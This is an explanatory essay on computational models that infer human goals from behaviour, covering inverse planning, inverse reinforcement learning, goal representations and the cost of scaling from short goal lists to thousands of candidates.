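# Inferring what people want from thousands of possible goals: why theory-of-mind models work with short lists, and how to scale them

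## Inferring a goal from behaviour

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute goals, desires and beliefs to others and to use them to explain and predict their behaviour. Most computational models of it address the narrower task of inferring what a person wants from a few movements. Suppose a household robot watches someone walk into a kitchen, where a cup and a kettle are on the counter to the left and the fridge is on the right. The person says nothing and heads left. If the robot could tell early enough what the person wanted, it could fetch it, clear the counter, or at least keep out of the way.

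The literature uses everyday words for mental states rather loosely, so they need defining first. A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that there is water in the kettle. A desire is anything a person wants, whether or not they are acting on it now. A goal is a desired outcome that a person is now acting to bring about. An intention is a commitment to one particular way of getting what one wants; Bratman (1987) treated intentions as elements of partial plans of action. Desires and intentions are easy to confuse because both express a favourable attitude toward some state of affairs and often move a person to bring it about (Malle and Knobe, 2001).

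*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of how a desire differs from a goal. Bob wants breakfast. He can cook at home, walk to the café near his house or go to a coffee shop that is out of his way. If he cooks, he may first have to go to the grocery store, where an observer would see that his goal is to buy coffee and milk. His desire is still breakfast. One desire can therefore lead to many different goals, though the difference is hardly noticeable for a robot that only has to choose between a cup, a kettle and a fridge.

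### Inverse planning

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe theory of mind as an inference problem in which an observer sees a little of a process and has to identify the hidden variables that produced it. A forward model predicts behaviour from beliefs and desires, and an inverse model infers beliefs and desires from behaviour. Inverse planning uses the forward model to build the inverse one. For each candidate goal, the observer uses a planner to predict how a person with that goal would move through a given kitchen. The observer then favours the goals whose predictions closely match what the person did.

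Bayes' rule settles how strongly to favour them:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person moved. The kettle might have a high prior at seven in the morning. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone with this goal would act as the person did, which the planner calculates. We multiply the two for each candidate, then divide by the sum of these products over all the candidates so that the results add up to 1. Each result is a posterior, the probability of the goal after the evidence. The environment appears throughout because the same movement can mean different things in different rooms. For example, a detour around a table is weak evidence about a person's goal if the table blocks every route.

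The planner distinguishes the method from a table of habits. According to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, earlier programs for recognising plans were either given the probability of each action under each goal or estimated it from a large record of past behaviour. A planner derives that probability from the layout of the room and the effort of moving through it. If someone moves the fridge, the predictions change without anyone collecting new data. A neural network can instead learn to infer goals directly from movements, but this has taken a large number of examples. Jara-Ettinger, in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, cites a system that needed 32 million training examples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant who learned that way would need almost 175,000 labelled episodes a day.

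*Who Knows What* (2026) lists the Bayesian approach as one of three strands of current work on machine theory of mind, and describes newer versions in which a language model estimates the likelihoods.

### The Boltzmann choice rule

If the planner assumed a person who never errs, a single wasted step would have a likelihood of zero under the person's true goal, and Bayes' rule would then exclude that goal for good. Most models therefore assume someone who usually takes the best action and sometimes takes a worse one. The standard way to write this down is the Boltzmann choice rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. In the version with plan costs, which appears in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), it reads:

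P(a | s, g) = exp(−β · C(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(−β · C(s, a′, g))

Here s is the situation as the person believes it to be, a is an action and g is a goal. C(s, a, g) is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching g that begins with a, and the sum runs over every action a′ the person could take. An action becomes exponentially more probable as this cost falls.

The parameter β says how reliably the person picks the cheaper action. Say that one move puts the person on a five-step route to the kettle and the only other move puts them on a seven-step route, with each step costing one unit. At β = 0 the two moves are equally probable. At β = 0.5 the person takes the shorter route 73% of the time, at β = 1 the figure is 88%, and at β = 2 it is 98%. Only differences in cost matter. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every cost, so a value of β means nothing until one knows the unit. (Notation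 varies. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues divide utility by a parameter τ, so that in their model a low value marks the more rational agent.)

Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, describe β as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the person, rather than a fact about the person. It controls how much each step counts as evidence. When β is zero, every action is equally probable under every goal, so the posterior stays equal to the prior. One clumsy step can outweigh all the earlier ones if β is very high.

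Ruiz-Serra and Harré justify the Boltzmann rule using information theory. Among all the probability distributions over actions that have a given expected value, the Boltzmann distribution has the greatest entropy, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. That makes it a sensible default, but not an accurate picture of human error. Ho and Griffiths point out that psychologists since the 1970s have documented systematic departures from rational choice. Under the Boltzmann rule, however, the probability of an error depends only on how much worse the action is than the alternatives. Someone who walks to the shelf where the kettle used to stand is acting on an outdated belief, not making a random slip. If the robot's model can't represent that belief, the robot can only treat the walk as a surprisingly inefficient step.

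Jara-Ettinger makes the related criticism that these models assume everyone chooses in the same way, whereas real people forget, get impatient and miss solutions that seem obvious afterwards. But he also suggests that human theory of mind may succeed because it only approximates how people choose. If so, a crude rule could be enough to reproduce what human observers conclude, though it may not be enough for a robot that has to be right about the person.

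### Three goals in a kitchen

In the kitchen example, the cup, the kettle and the fridge each start with a prior probability of one third. The person's first step is toward the counter. This is a good first step toward the cup or the kettle, so the planner gives it a probability of 0.7 under each of those goals, and 0.2 under the fridge goal. These probabilities need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different goal. The equal priors cancel, and the posterior probability of the kettle is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.2), or about 0.44.

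The second step turns toward the kettle's end of the counter. Its likelihoods are 0.1 for the cup, 0.8 for the kettle and 0.1 for the fridge. Using the posterior from the first step as the prior is equivalent to multiplying the two steps' likelihoods for each goal, which gives 0.07 for the cup, 0.56 for the kettle and 0.02 for the fridge. These sum to 0.65, so the kettle's posterior probability is 0.56 divided by 0.65, or 0.86.

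| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of step 1 | Posterior after step 1 | Likelihood of step 2 | Posterior after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Kettle | 0.33 | 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.86 |
| Fridge | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The first step did not help distinguish the cup from the kettle. The kettle ends up eight times as probable as the cup entirely because of the second step, which has a likelihood of 0.8 if the goal is the kettle and 0.1 if it is the cup. A robot that had to act after the first step could have concluded with some confidence that the goal was not the fridge, but it would have had to guess between the cup and the kettle.

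The likelihoods would come from the Boltzmann rule. If β = 1 and the only moves from the doorway were toward the counter and toward the fridge, a person whose goal is the fridge would start toward the counter with probability 0.2 if doing so added about 1.4 units to the cost of reaching the fridge.

The same method extends to beliefs. The observer scores pairs of a goal and a belief by working out how someone with that goal and belief would act. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses this setup, defines a belief as a probability distribution over possible states of the world, and compares the pairs by their relative log-likelihoods.

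### Inverse reinforcement learning

Engineers arrived at much the same idea starting from reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state, that collects as much reward as possible. The reward function gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from behaviour. Ruiz-Serra and Harré reproduce the definition by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who named the problem. In his definition, the observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, along with the agent's sensory inputs if needed and a model of the environment if there is one. The observer must then determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

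In the usual formulation, the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a). For the kitchen, the features φ might be having hot water, having something cold to drink and the number of steps walked. The algorithm searches for weights θ that make the observed behaviour optimal or nearly so. Many reward functions usually do this, including useless ones such as a reward of zero everywhere. Because the weights can take any value, the method doesn't literally choose from a list of goals, but in its basic form it still needs a designer to write the list of features. If the designer leaves out the window above the counter, no choice of weights can represent a wish for fresh air.

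According to Ho and Griffiths, the two traditions differ mainly in their data. Cognitive scientists want to explain how people draw quick conclusions from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, so they use Bayesian methods and structured hypotheses about discrete objects. Engineers more often have large sets of expert demonstrations and fit weights to continuous features. A robot in someone's kitchen is closer to the first situation, since it may see only two steps before it has to decide.

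Jara-Ettinger maps the parts of inverse reinforcement learning onto theory of mind. The agent's model of the world corresponds to a person's beliefs, and the reward function to their desires. The model and reward function together produce a policy, much as beliefs and desires determine what a person intends to do. Carrying out the policy changes the world, and the agent then revises its model, as a person revises their beliefs after seeing what happened.

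He adds that in practice there is little agreement on this mapping, and models differ in what the reward function represents. In some it represents a goal. In the mazes used by Baker and colleagues (2009), for example, every move carries a small penalty until the agent reaches one particular place. In others it represents a set of desires. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives a hungry student a separate utility for each of three food trucks. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues place desires a level above the reward function, as expressions such as "coffee and milk, or else tea", and Jara-Ettinger reads the reward function in their model as an intention that holds only in its context.

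Whether a robot interprets what it infers as a goal, a desire or an intention determines what it can carry over to the next occasion. A goal ends once the person reaches it. A desire should help predict what the same person does tomorrow, perhaps in a different kitchen. An intention may reveal very little beyond the moment. Bob in the grocery store, for example, might never go there on a day when he eats at the café.

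### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues (2009) tested inverse planning quantitatively against human judgement. In their first experiment, 16 people watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze on a 17-by-9 grid. The cover story described the dots as intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The letters A, B and C marked three possible goals. A and B stayed in the two right-hand corners, while C took one of four positions. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it, and the dot went around the wall or through the gap. These variations produced 99 animations. Each stopped partway, and the participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two against it.

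The researchers compared four models. M1, the simplest, has one fixed goal and treats every detour as noise. M2 allows the goal to change after any step, with probability γ. M3 keeps a single final goal but allows a subgoal on the way, with prior probability κ. H is a simple heuristic in which the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved toward, regardless of its earlier path.

| Model | Assumption about goals | Correlation with people's judgements, experiment 1 |
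|---|---|---|
| M1 | One fixed goal | 0.82 |
| M2 | The goal can change | 0.97 |
| M3 | One subgoal on the way | 0.93 |
| H | Latest movement only | 0.96 |

The heuristic's score slightly weakens the case for the theory. On most trials the dot's latest movement already pointed to the right answer, and a full planner added nothing. The models' predictions differed on the trials where the wall had a gap. In some of these the dot went around the wall anyway, and its next moves were equally good for reaching A and B. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, apparently because a dot heading for B would have used the gap. The heuristic rated the two about equally because it ignored the earlier path, while the three planning models reproduced the preference for A. When the dot then turned sharply toward B, people switched to B. M2 reproduced this switch by inferring a change of goal, whereas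 M1 still rated A as more likely.

M1 matched people best at β = 0.5 and M2 at β = 2. M1 had no way to represent a change of mind, so it could account for a detour only by treating the dot as erratic in general. A model with too few kinds of goal tends to treat behaviour it can't otherwise explain as irrational.

In the second experiment, people saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. M2 had a correlation of 0.95 and the heuristic 0.91, while M1 and M3, which cannot let the goal change along a path, had correlations of 0.57 and 0.58. In the third experiment, 23 participants watched a dot make one or more trips to a visible target and then, instead of judging its goal, predicted its route from a new starting point. Repeated detours through the same square suggested a subgoal there. M3 had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.54 for extended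 versions of M2 and the heuristic, and M1 did no better than chance. People evidently use different notions of a goal in different settings, and none of these models covers them all.

The maze models assumed that the dot could see everything, so they left out beliefs. Baker and colleagues (2017) removed that assumption with the food trucks. A student leaves his office and sees a Korean truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and turns back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he most wanted Mexican food and had thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Across 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student always knew which trucks were there, the correlation was 0.72 for desires,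 and there was no correlation for beliefs.

All these correlations measure agreement with human observers. The experimenters designed the paths, so there was no real person whose goal a model could get right or wrong. They also chose β to fit the observers' ratings. A robot in a kitchen has no such ratings for setting β, and it needs to infer the person's actual goal.

The models were also given a list of candidate goals to rank, and never had to come up with one themselves. In the first maze experiment, the models and the participants received the same three candidates, marked with letters on the screen. The food-truck model had three trucks and a preset grid of utilities for them. In the third maze experiment, M3 could place a goal or a subgoal on any square, visible or not. The maze still supplied the list, with at most 136 squares and about 18,000 ordered pairs, which a computer can run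 through. But the candidates did not include exploring or keeping away from something, and changing β, γ or κ could not have added them.

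## How many desires people have and how to write them down

Before an inverse-planning model can rank candidate goals, someone has to write them down, and most researchers have written down very few. The three targets in the first maze experiment and the food-truck study were typical. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, whose model allows for much more complicated desires, also put only three locations on their map. In Block Words, another common test, an observer guesses the word that someone is spelling with a stack of lettered blocks. Early versions had a fixed list of 5 to 20 words, according to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024). Engineers have also used short lists in assistance games, where a person and a machine share one reward function that only the person knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that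 earlier games of this type had fewer than 20 possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that computational models of goal inference have assumed "a small and fixed set of possible goals". Some of the same researchers at MIT had earlier developed an algorithm that could infer a goal even from a plan that failed, but Gordon (2020), in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, reported that they had tried it "only in relatively small planning problems over fixed sets of goals". Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, reviewed the field and found that Bayesian models often scale badly and that researchers often test them in quite simplistic scenarios.

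A short list was a sensible choice for most of this work. An experimenter testing whether people reason like a planner or like a simple heuristic only needs the two predictions to differ, and three goals are enough for that. Larger goal sets have come from games with a clear rule for what counts as a goal, which nobody has for what a person might want in a kitchen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let the hidden word be any English word that the blocks could spell, which gave between 145 and 807 candidates. Laidlaw and colleagues used house-building in Minecraft, where there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

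### Counting human desires

The number of things people want depends on what one counts. One could list the kinds of desire people have, such as staying healthy, but not all their specific goals, such as running ten kilometres before Sunday. For a household robot, the relevant number is how many specific goals someone might plausibly have in a given room at a given moment.

Psychologists have been listing kinds of desire, which they usually call motives, since at least the 1930s. Most of the lists that Talevich, Read and colleagues review in *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* (2017) have between 5 and 57 entries. Chulef, Read and Walsh (2001) made a much longer one. They collected 135 motives from the research literature and had volunteers sort them into groups by similarity. Their list left out most things people try to avoid, such as rejection and anxiety. Talevich and colleagues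 added these and some others, bringing the total to 161.

They then asked people in the US to sort the motives on a computer by dragging similar ones into the same box. The 489 people who sorted the full set took about 45 minutes each, whereas rating the similarity of every pair would have required 12,880 judgements and about 11 hours. The researchers used cluster analysis to group the motives that people had often put together, and identified five levels in the resulting hierarchy. The lowest level has 44 clusters, such as "Avoid Effort", which contains avoiding work, avoiding responsibility and procrastinating. The highest has three, which they named meaning, communion and agency.

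The figure of 44 is partly a matter of judgement, since the senior researchers settled on it after some debate about which clusters were distinct. *Psychometric Analysis of a Postulated Set of Evolved Human Motives* (2021) points out that psychologists have never agreed on how many motives there are. They even count the old lists differently. Talevich and colleagues credit Henry Murray with 44 variables of personality and Abraham Maslow with five kinds of need, while the 2021 paper gives 23 needs for Murray and 12 for Maslow.

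A more serious problem for a robot is that motives are too broad. USC Dornsife, where the taxonomy originated, says it includes "fairly specific goals", but these are entries like having a good job. The 161 motives include pleasing God, getting revenge and keeping one's desk in order, but not hunger or thirst. The nearest match for someone who wants coffee may be "To be alert or attentive", and a robot that correctly inferred this would still not know whether the person wanted sugar.

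People name many specific goals when researchers ask for them. For *A hierarchical taxonomy of top managers' goals*, Bateman, O'Neill and Kenworthy-U'Ren (2002) interviewed 75 company founders and presidents, who stated 2,182 goals, or about 29 each. The researchers sorted these into ten categories by content, so knowing a goal's category would still leave about 200 possibilities on average, even among the goals of 75 people in one line of work. ZME Science reports that the psychologist Ben Wilkowski and colleagues similarly started with more than 140,000 English nouns, kept 1,060 that seemed relevant to human goals, and reduced these to four broad components of motivation.

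The survey behind BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 simulated everyday activities for testing robots, comes closest to a full count of what people want household robots to do. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with 540 activities from time-use surveys, which record how people spend their days. They added activities from WikiHow, which has more than 180,000 how-to articles, because time-use surveys miss things that people rarely do. After removing duplicates and anything their simulator could not handle, they had 2,090 activities. They asked 1,461 people online to rate batches of 50 activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do each one.

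Average scores ranged from 1.9 to 9.3. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and recreational activities such as playing games scored lowest. There were around 200 cleaning activities and more than 200 cooking activities. The benchmark uses the 909 highest-scoring activities and 91 from an earlier version.

These scores measure what people would hand over to a robot, which is different from what they want. Someone who loves playing cards does not want a robot to play for them, but a robot that watches people still needs to recognise that goal, for example so that it does not clear away the cards. About 93% of respondents reported no disability, although disabled people are among the people household robots might help most.

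The total of 2,090 also depends on what the simulator could represent. Li and colleagues dropped activities that involve other people or live animals, take more than a day, or need a sense other than sight. They excluded sweetening food under the last rule, so they might have excluded putting sugar in coffee too. The remaining activities are still fairly general. Putting away groceries can involve any five pieces of fruit, for example, and cooking dinner covers many different dinners. A count of specific household goals would be far higher than 2,090.

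Block Words gives an exact count of the goals that fit one situation. Each scene had 9 to 11 blocks, and the goal was to spell a hidden word. Ten blocks with different letters can form 2,606,400 strings of three to eight letters, the lengths allowed for the word, but the dictionary allowed at most 807 words in any scene. Word frequencies narrow the choice further, because people are more likely to spell a common word than a rare one. So the set of goals worth considering can be thousands of times smaller than the set of things a person could physically do. A kitchen robot would need an equivalent of the dictionary that covers many more than 11 objects.

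### Ways to write down a goal

The number of goals a model can consider also depends on the language its designer writes them in. Suppose someone wants coffee with sugar, but only after eating. Researchers have used at least six forms that could express this desire, with varying success.

| Form | The coffee desire in that form |
|---|---|
| Label | Goal 17 |
| Target state | The person has eaten and has a cup of coffee with sugar in it |
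| Weighted features | One number each for coffee, sugar and having eaten, added together |
| Temporal formula | eat Then (coffee And sugar) |
| Program | Add a point whenever the person drinks coffee with sugar, if they have already eaten |
| Sentence | "I'd like coffee with sugar, but not before I've eaten" |

A label is a bare name, like the letters A, B and C in the maze. It can stand for any goal, as long as the designer separately supplies a test for whether the person has reached it. But labels have no parts. If goal 18 is coffee with sugar and milk, the model can't use its label to work out that it shares most of its steps with a similar goal, such as coffee with sugar.

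A target state describes how the world should be when the person has finished. Li and colleagues write it as a set of logical conditions on objects, for example that the food is cooked and on top of a plate, so many physical arrangements can satisfy the same description. This works well for coffee with sugar but less well for coffee "only after eating", because someone who drinks the coffee before eating can end up in the same state as someone who eats first. The designer can fix this by adding a marker to the state that records whether the person had eaten before they drank, but then has to foresee every piece of history that might matter to someone.

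Some goals depend entirely on the history of what a person has done. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) mentions Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space in a grocery store's car park. No single photograph of the car park could show whether he had succeeded.

Weighted features, the usual form in inverse reinforcement learning, can represent how much a person wants something. With suitable weights, a model can predict that someone will cross the room for sugar but won't go out to the shop for it. Labels and target states can't represent this unless the designer attaches a number to them.

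A weighted sum has trouble with combinations, though. Say that coffee alone is worth 0 to this person, sugar alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 1. Then both weights must be 0, so the sum for coffee and sugar together is also 0. The designer can add a feature for the pair, but with 20 basic features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the designer would have to decide in advance which of them people care about.

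This is part of a broader criticism by Jara-Ettinger, who argues that reward functions fail to capture the logical and temporal structure of desires. A desire can depend on another desire, as when someone enjoys coffee only after eating, or on context, as when coffee appeals more in the morning. Some people like coffee and milk separately but dislike them together. He adds that we can't tell where a reward comes from if we have only a number for each state of the world. A robot that has learned only that one particular cup of coffee was worth 1 can't work out what the person would want in a kitchen that has honey but no sugar.

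A reward function could represent all of these desires if it assigned a number to every possible history instead of every state, so Jara-Ettinger's criticism applies to reward functions as people normally write them. But a table of all possible histories would be useless in practice, because it would be enormous and nothing in it would carry over to a new kitchen.

People tell each other what they want in sentences, and a sentence can easily express the coffee desire. However, a planner cannot use a sentence to calculate how much effort the goal would take. Someone first has to decide whether a biscuit counts as eating, and then turn the words into conditions that a computer can check. Researchers did this translation by hand in the work on formulas and programs described below, but language models can now do part of it.

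### Desires built from parts

Velez-Ginorio and colleagues write a desire as a formula. They objected that in earlier models each desire could be fulfilled in only one way, by reaching one physical state. Their grammar combines simple goals, such as reaching a location, using And, Or and Then. It can apply these words again to its own results, so a few simple goals can produce formulas of any length.

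To get from a formula to behaviour, the model first lists every ordered sequence of goals that would satisfy the desire. If someone wants either tea or coffee with milk, followed by a scone, there are three such sequences:

- tea, scone
- coffee, milk, scone
- milk, coffee, scone

Each sequence is one possible intention. The model assumes that people usually choose the intention with the best balance of reward and cost, and then carry it out efficiently. To calculate the likelihood of the observed actions under a desire, the model multiplies the probability of each possible intention given the desire by the probability of the actions given that intention, then adds up the results. The prior favours shorter formulas.

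The researchers tested this on 33 people, who saw 19 pictures of an agent visiting one or more of three locations, A, B and C. Eight pictures showed a single trip and 11 showed trips on two days. For each picture, people rated three possible desires from 0 ("Definitely not") to 10 ("Definitely").

In one case the agent went to A and then to C, which were equally close to its starting point. People thought "A then C" was the most likely desire, ahead of "A and C". Both formulas fit the path and are equally long, so simplicity cannot explain the preference. In the model, the preference comes from the number of intentions, or ways of carrying out the desire, that each formula allows. Someone who wants A and C in any order has two equally good options and would choose this one only half the time, whereas someone who wants A and then C would always choose it. This makes "A then C" twice as probable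 as "A and C". When the agent took the same route on a second day, the ratio rose to four to one, and people also became more confident that the order mattered.

Across all the pictures, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings. A simpler version, which kept the preference for short formulas but ignored how likely each desire was to produce the path, had a correlation of 0.80. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.009 to 0.18, so the full model's advantage could be quite small. In each case, people rated only the model's own top three desires. The experiment shows that people rank these desires much as the model does, but they might have come up with different ones on their own.

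The grammar can't express the coffee desire correctly because it has no word for conditions. The closest formula is "eat Then (coffee And sugar)", but this describes someone who wants to eat. The person in the example might not be hungry, and simply doesn't want coffee on an empty stomach. A robot that used the formula might make them toast even if they didn't want to eat. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues say people probably also use If, Any and Not when they reason about desires, but their grammar doesn't include these words.

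### How fast the space grows

Suppose people in a household have just 20 basic desires, such as coffee, sugar, toast, quiet and a warm room, and a person can have any combination of them at a given moment. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If each desire can be absent, present, or present only after eating, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. If we ignore conditions but count the order in which the person satisfies the desires, there are about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences.

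The number of possible formulas grows in a similar way. In the table below, a formula's parts are the basic desires in it, so the coffee formula has three parts (eat, coffee and sugar). With 20 basic desires, there are 20 × 20 × 20 ways to choose three parts, 3 × 3 ways to connect them with And, Or or Then, and two ways to place the brackets, which makes 144,000 formulas.

| Parts in the formula | Formulas with 3 basic desires | Formulas with 20 basic desires |
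|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 2 | 27 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 486 | 144,000 |
| 4 | 10,935 | 21,600,000 |

Some of these formulas mean the same thing, such as "coffee And sugar" and "sugar And coffee", so there are fewer different desires than formulas. But the table shows why using three locations made the experiment manageable. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues had the model list formulas, starting with the shortest, and compare them. There are only 516 formulas of up to three parts with three locations, but 145,220 with 20 basic desires.

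A richer language can express more of what people want, but it also makes any particular desire harder to find because there are more possible formulas. For example, if the designer added "if" as a fourth connecting word to get the coffee desire right, the number of three-part formulas with 20 basic desires would rise from 144,000 to 256,000.

### Goals as programs

Programs take this trade-off further. Davidson and colleagues represent a goal as a program that takes a record of what someone did and returns a score. A program can count, compare and track the order of events. It can also give partial credit, so Gareth Wild could get a point for every new parking space. A version of the coffee program could give full marks for the first cup of the day, half for the second and nothing after that.

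To find out what kinds of goals people invent, the researchers built a virtual bedroom full of children's toys and asked participants to make up a single-player game with a score. Participants described their games in ordinary language, and the researchers translated all 98 by hand into a small programming language. Every program specifies how to play and how to score, and some also specify how to set up the room or when the game ends. The researchers concede that the translation probably lost something.

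The games reflected a lot of common sense. People mostly threw balls and stacked blocks. A few made up games that involved throwing blocks, but nobody asked the player to stack balls, though the language can describe such a game. Any language broad enough to express every game people might want to play will also include a huge number that nobody would want to play.

Davidson and colleagues therefore needed a way to tell sensible programs from the rest. They described each program by 89 features, such as how deeply its expressions are nested and whether any of them are redundant. They then made corrupted copies of the 98 games by randomly regrowing parts of the programs, and fitted a weighted sum of the features so that the original games scored higher than the corrupted ones. To create new games, they ran an evolutionary search that repeatedly mutated and recombined programs, keeping the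 highest-scoring one of each type so that the results stayed varied. Of the 2,000 programs the search produced, 1,889 scored higher than the lowest-scoring human game.

Next, 100 people rated human and computer-generated games on seven qualities, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. When the search had produced a type of game that participants had also invented, its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the human games on any of the seven. Raters found generated games of other types harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like than the human games. Often each part of such a game made sense, but the parts had little to do with one another, as in a game that combined throwing a golf ball with placing blocks.

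This is good evidence that programs can represent the goals people come up with, at least for games in one room. It is weaker evidence about theory of mind, because the raters only judged whether the goals were plausible. Inferring which game a player is playing by watching them would be a further step, and the scoring function would then act as something like a prior over programs.

Davidson and colleagues also broke the programs for the 98 games down into 126 abstract structures, such as "the player holds an object", which stay the same whichever object is involved. The five most common structures made up 47.5% of all occurrences, so a model searching such a large space would often succeed quickly if it tried familiar structures first. But half of the structures appeared only once, and together these made up about 12% of occurrences. That is roughly the chance that the next structure someone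 uses will be new, according to the Good–Turing estimate, a standard rule of thumb in statistics. A fixed list of structures compiled from these games would therefore miss about one in eight. A language that builds goals out of smaller parts could still express the new structures, though the model would have to search far enough to find them.

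## What it costs to compare every goal

The kitchen example gave the likelihoods. To calculate them in a working system, the planner has to estimate the cost of the best plan that begins with each move the person could make. It does this for every candidate goal, and repeats it after every step because the person's position has changed. With three goals and two steps, the planner has to solve six planning problems.

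The robot needs a likelihood for every candidate goal to compute exact posteriors, because each posterior is a share of the total for all the candidates. It could compare just the kettle with the cup without considering the other goals.

Planning for even one goal can also be hard. The maze in the first experiment had at most 153 squares, so a planner could work out the best route to a goal from every square. In Block Words, ten lettered blocks can form 58,941,091 different sets of stacks, and an eleventh block raises the number to more than 800 million. Finding the shortest way to spell one word can mean searching a great many of these arrangements, and an exact observer might have to repeat the search for 807 words. In a kitchen, objects can also be open, full, hot or dirty, which multiplies the possibilities.

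### Making each goal cheaper

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues avoid most of this work by assuming that the person doesn't plan perfectly either. Some of them introduced the idea in 2020, in the algorithm that could infer a goal even from a failed plan. The model assumes the person thinks for a limited time before each action. The planner runs at most B steps of search from the current arrangement of blocks toward the goal, guided by its estimates of how much effort each route will take. It corrects these estimates using what it finds and converts them into action probabilities with the Boltzmann rule. It keeps the corrected estimates for the next action, so it doesn't have to start again.

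Limited search also helps the model explain mistakes. Someone who looks only a few moves ahead may bury a block that they will need later. A model that assumes perfect planning would treat this as strong evidence that they were spelling a different word. A planner with a small search budget may miss the problem too, and the model then gives the mistake a reasonable probability under the right goal.

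With G candidate goals and T observed actions, the calculation takes on the order of G × B × T search steps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set B to 100 because this value, together with their other settings, best matched people's guesses. The table shows how long the calculation would take with that value and ten observed actions, on a computer that can do a million search steps per second.

| Candidate goals | Search steps | Time |
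|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.003 seconds |
| 800 | 800,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 17 minutes |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 12 days |

Comparing eight hundred goals is easy, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran exact inference over every word in their game. A million goals are too many for a robot that has to react while someone is still crossing the kitchen. If a person can combine basic desires freely, 20 desires produce about a million combinations, and 30 produce about a billion. Using a thousand processors in parallel would make the comparison a thousand times faster, but adding ten more desires would cancel that gain.

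The budget of 100 suits short towers of blocks. Someone cooking a meal probably thinks further ahead, so B would have to rise as well. A trained network that replaces the search could further reduce the computation per goal. Limited search alone doesn't reduce the number of goals, but a method that generates a few promising candidates could avoid comparing the full list.

### Several goals at once

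The cost, G × B × T, grows in proportion to G, and G itself can grow exponentially, most obviously when people want several things at once. *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable* (Blokpoel, 2010) gives the example of a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble. He goes to the kitchen, finds a sour apple, puts it aside, keeps looking and then happily eats a candy bar. She concludes that he was hungry and wanted something sweet. He might have had other goals too, such as seeing how many bars were left or pretending that he hadn't heard her ask him to clean his room.

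The three maze models that Baker and colleagues tested could not represent this, because each allowed only one goal at a time, or one goal with a subgoal serving it. Blokpoel proved that this restriction makes the models tractable, meaning their running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. He then analysed a more general model in which the person can pursue many goals at once. Each possible goal is a variable with a few values. In the example, hunger can be little, medium or big, and the wish for something sweet can be present or absent.

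In later work, Blokpoel and other researchers write the number of these variables in a goal as |G|, which is easy to confuse with the G in the formula for the amount of computation. That G is the number of possible whole goals, where "hungry and wants something sweet" counts as one goal. If every variable has g possible values, then G = g^|G|. For 20 desires that are each present or absent, |G| is 20 and G is about a million. The amount of computation can therefore be linear in G and exponential in |G|.

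The general model is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case of it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which almost all computer scientists think is false. *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) compares polynomial and exponential running times. At the speed assumed in the paper, a problem of size 50 takes 25 milliseconds if the number of steps is the square of the size, but 130,312 days (about 357 years) if the number of steps doubles with each unit of size.

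Blokpoel's proof converts a logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a goal-inference problem. The puzzle is to decide whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every condition in a list holds. One condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is false". The proof replaces each variable with a goal that a person either has or lacks, and each condition with an observed action that the person takes only if the condition holds. For example, they might open the window only if they want fresh air, or don't care about quiet, or don't care about warmth.

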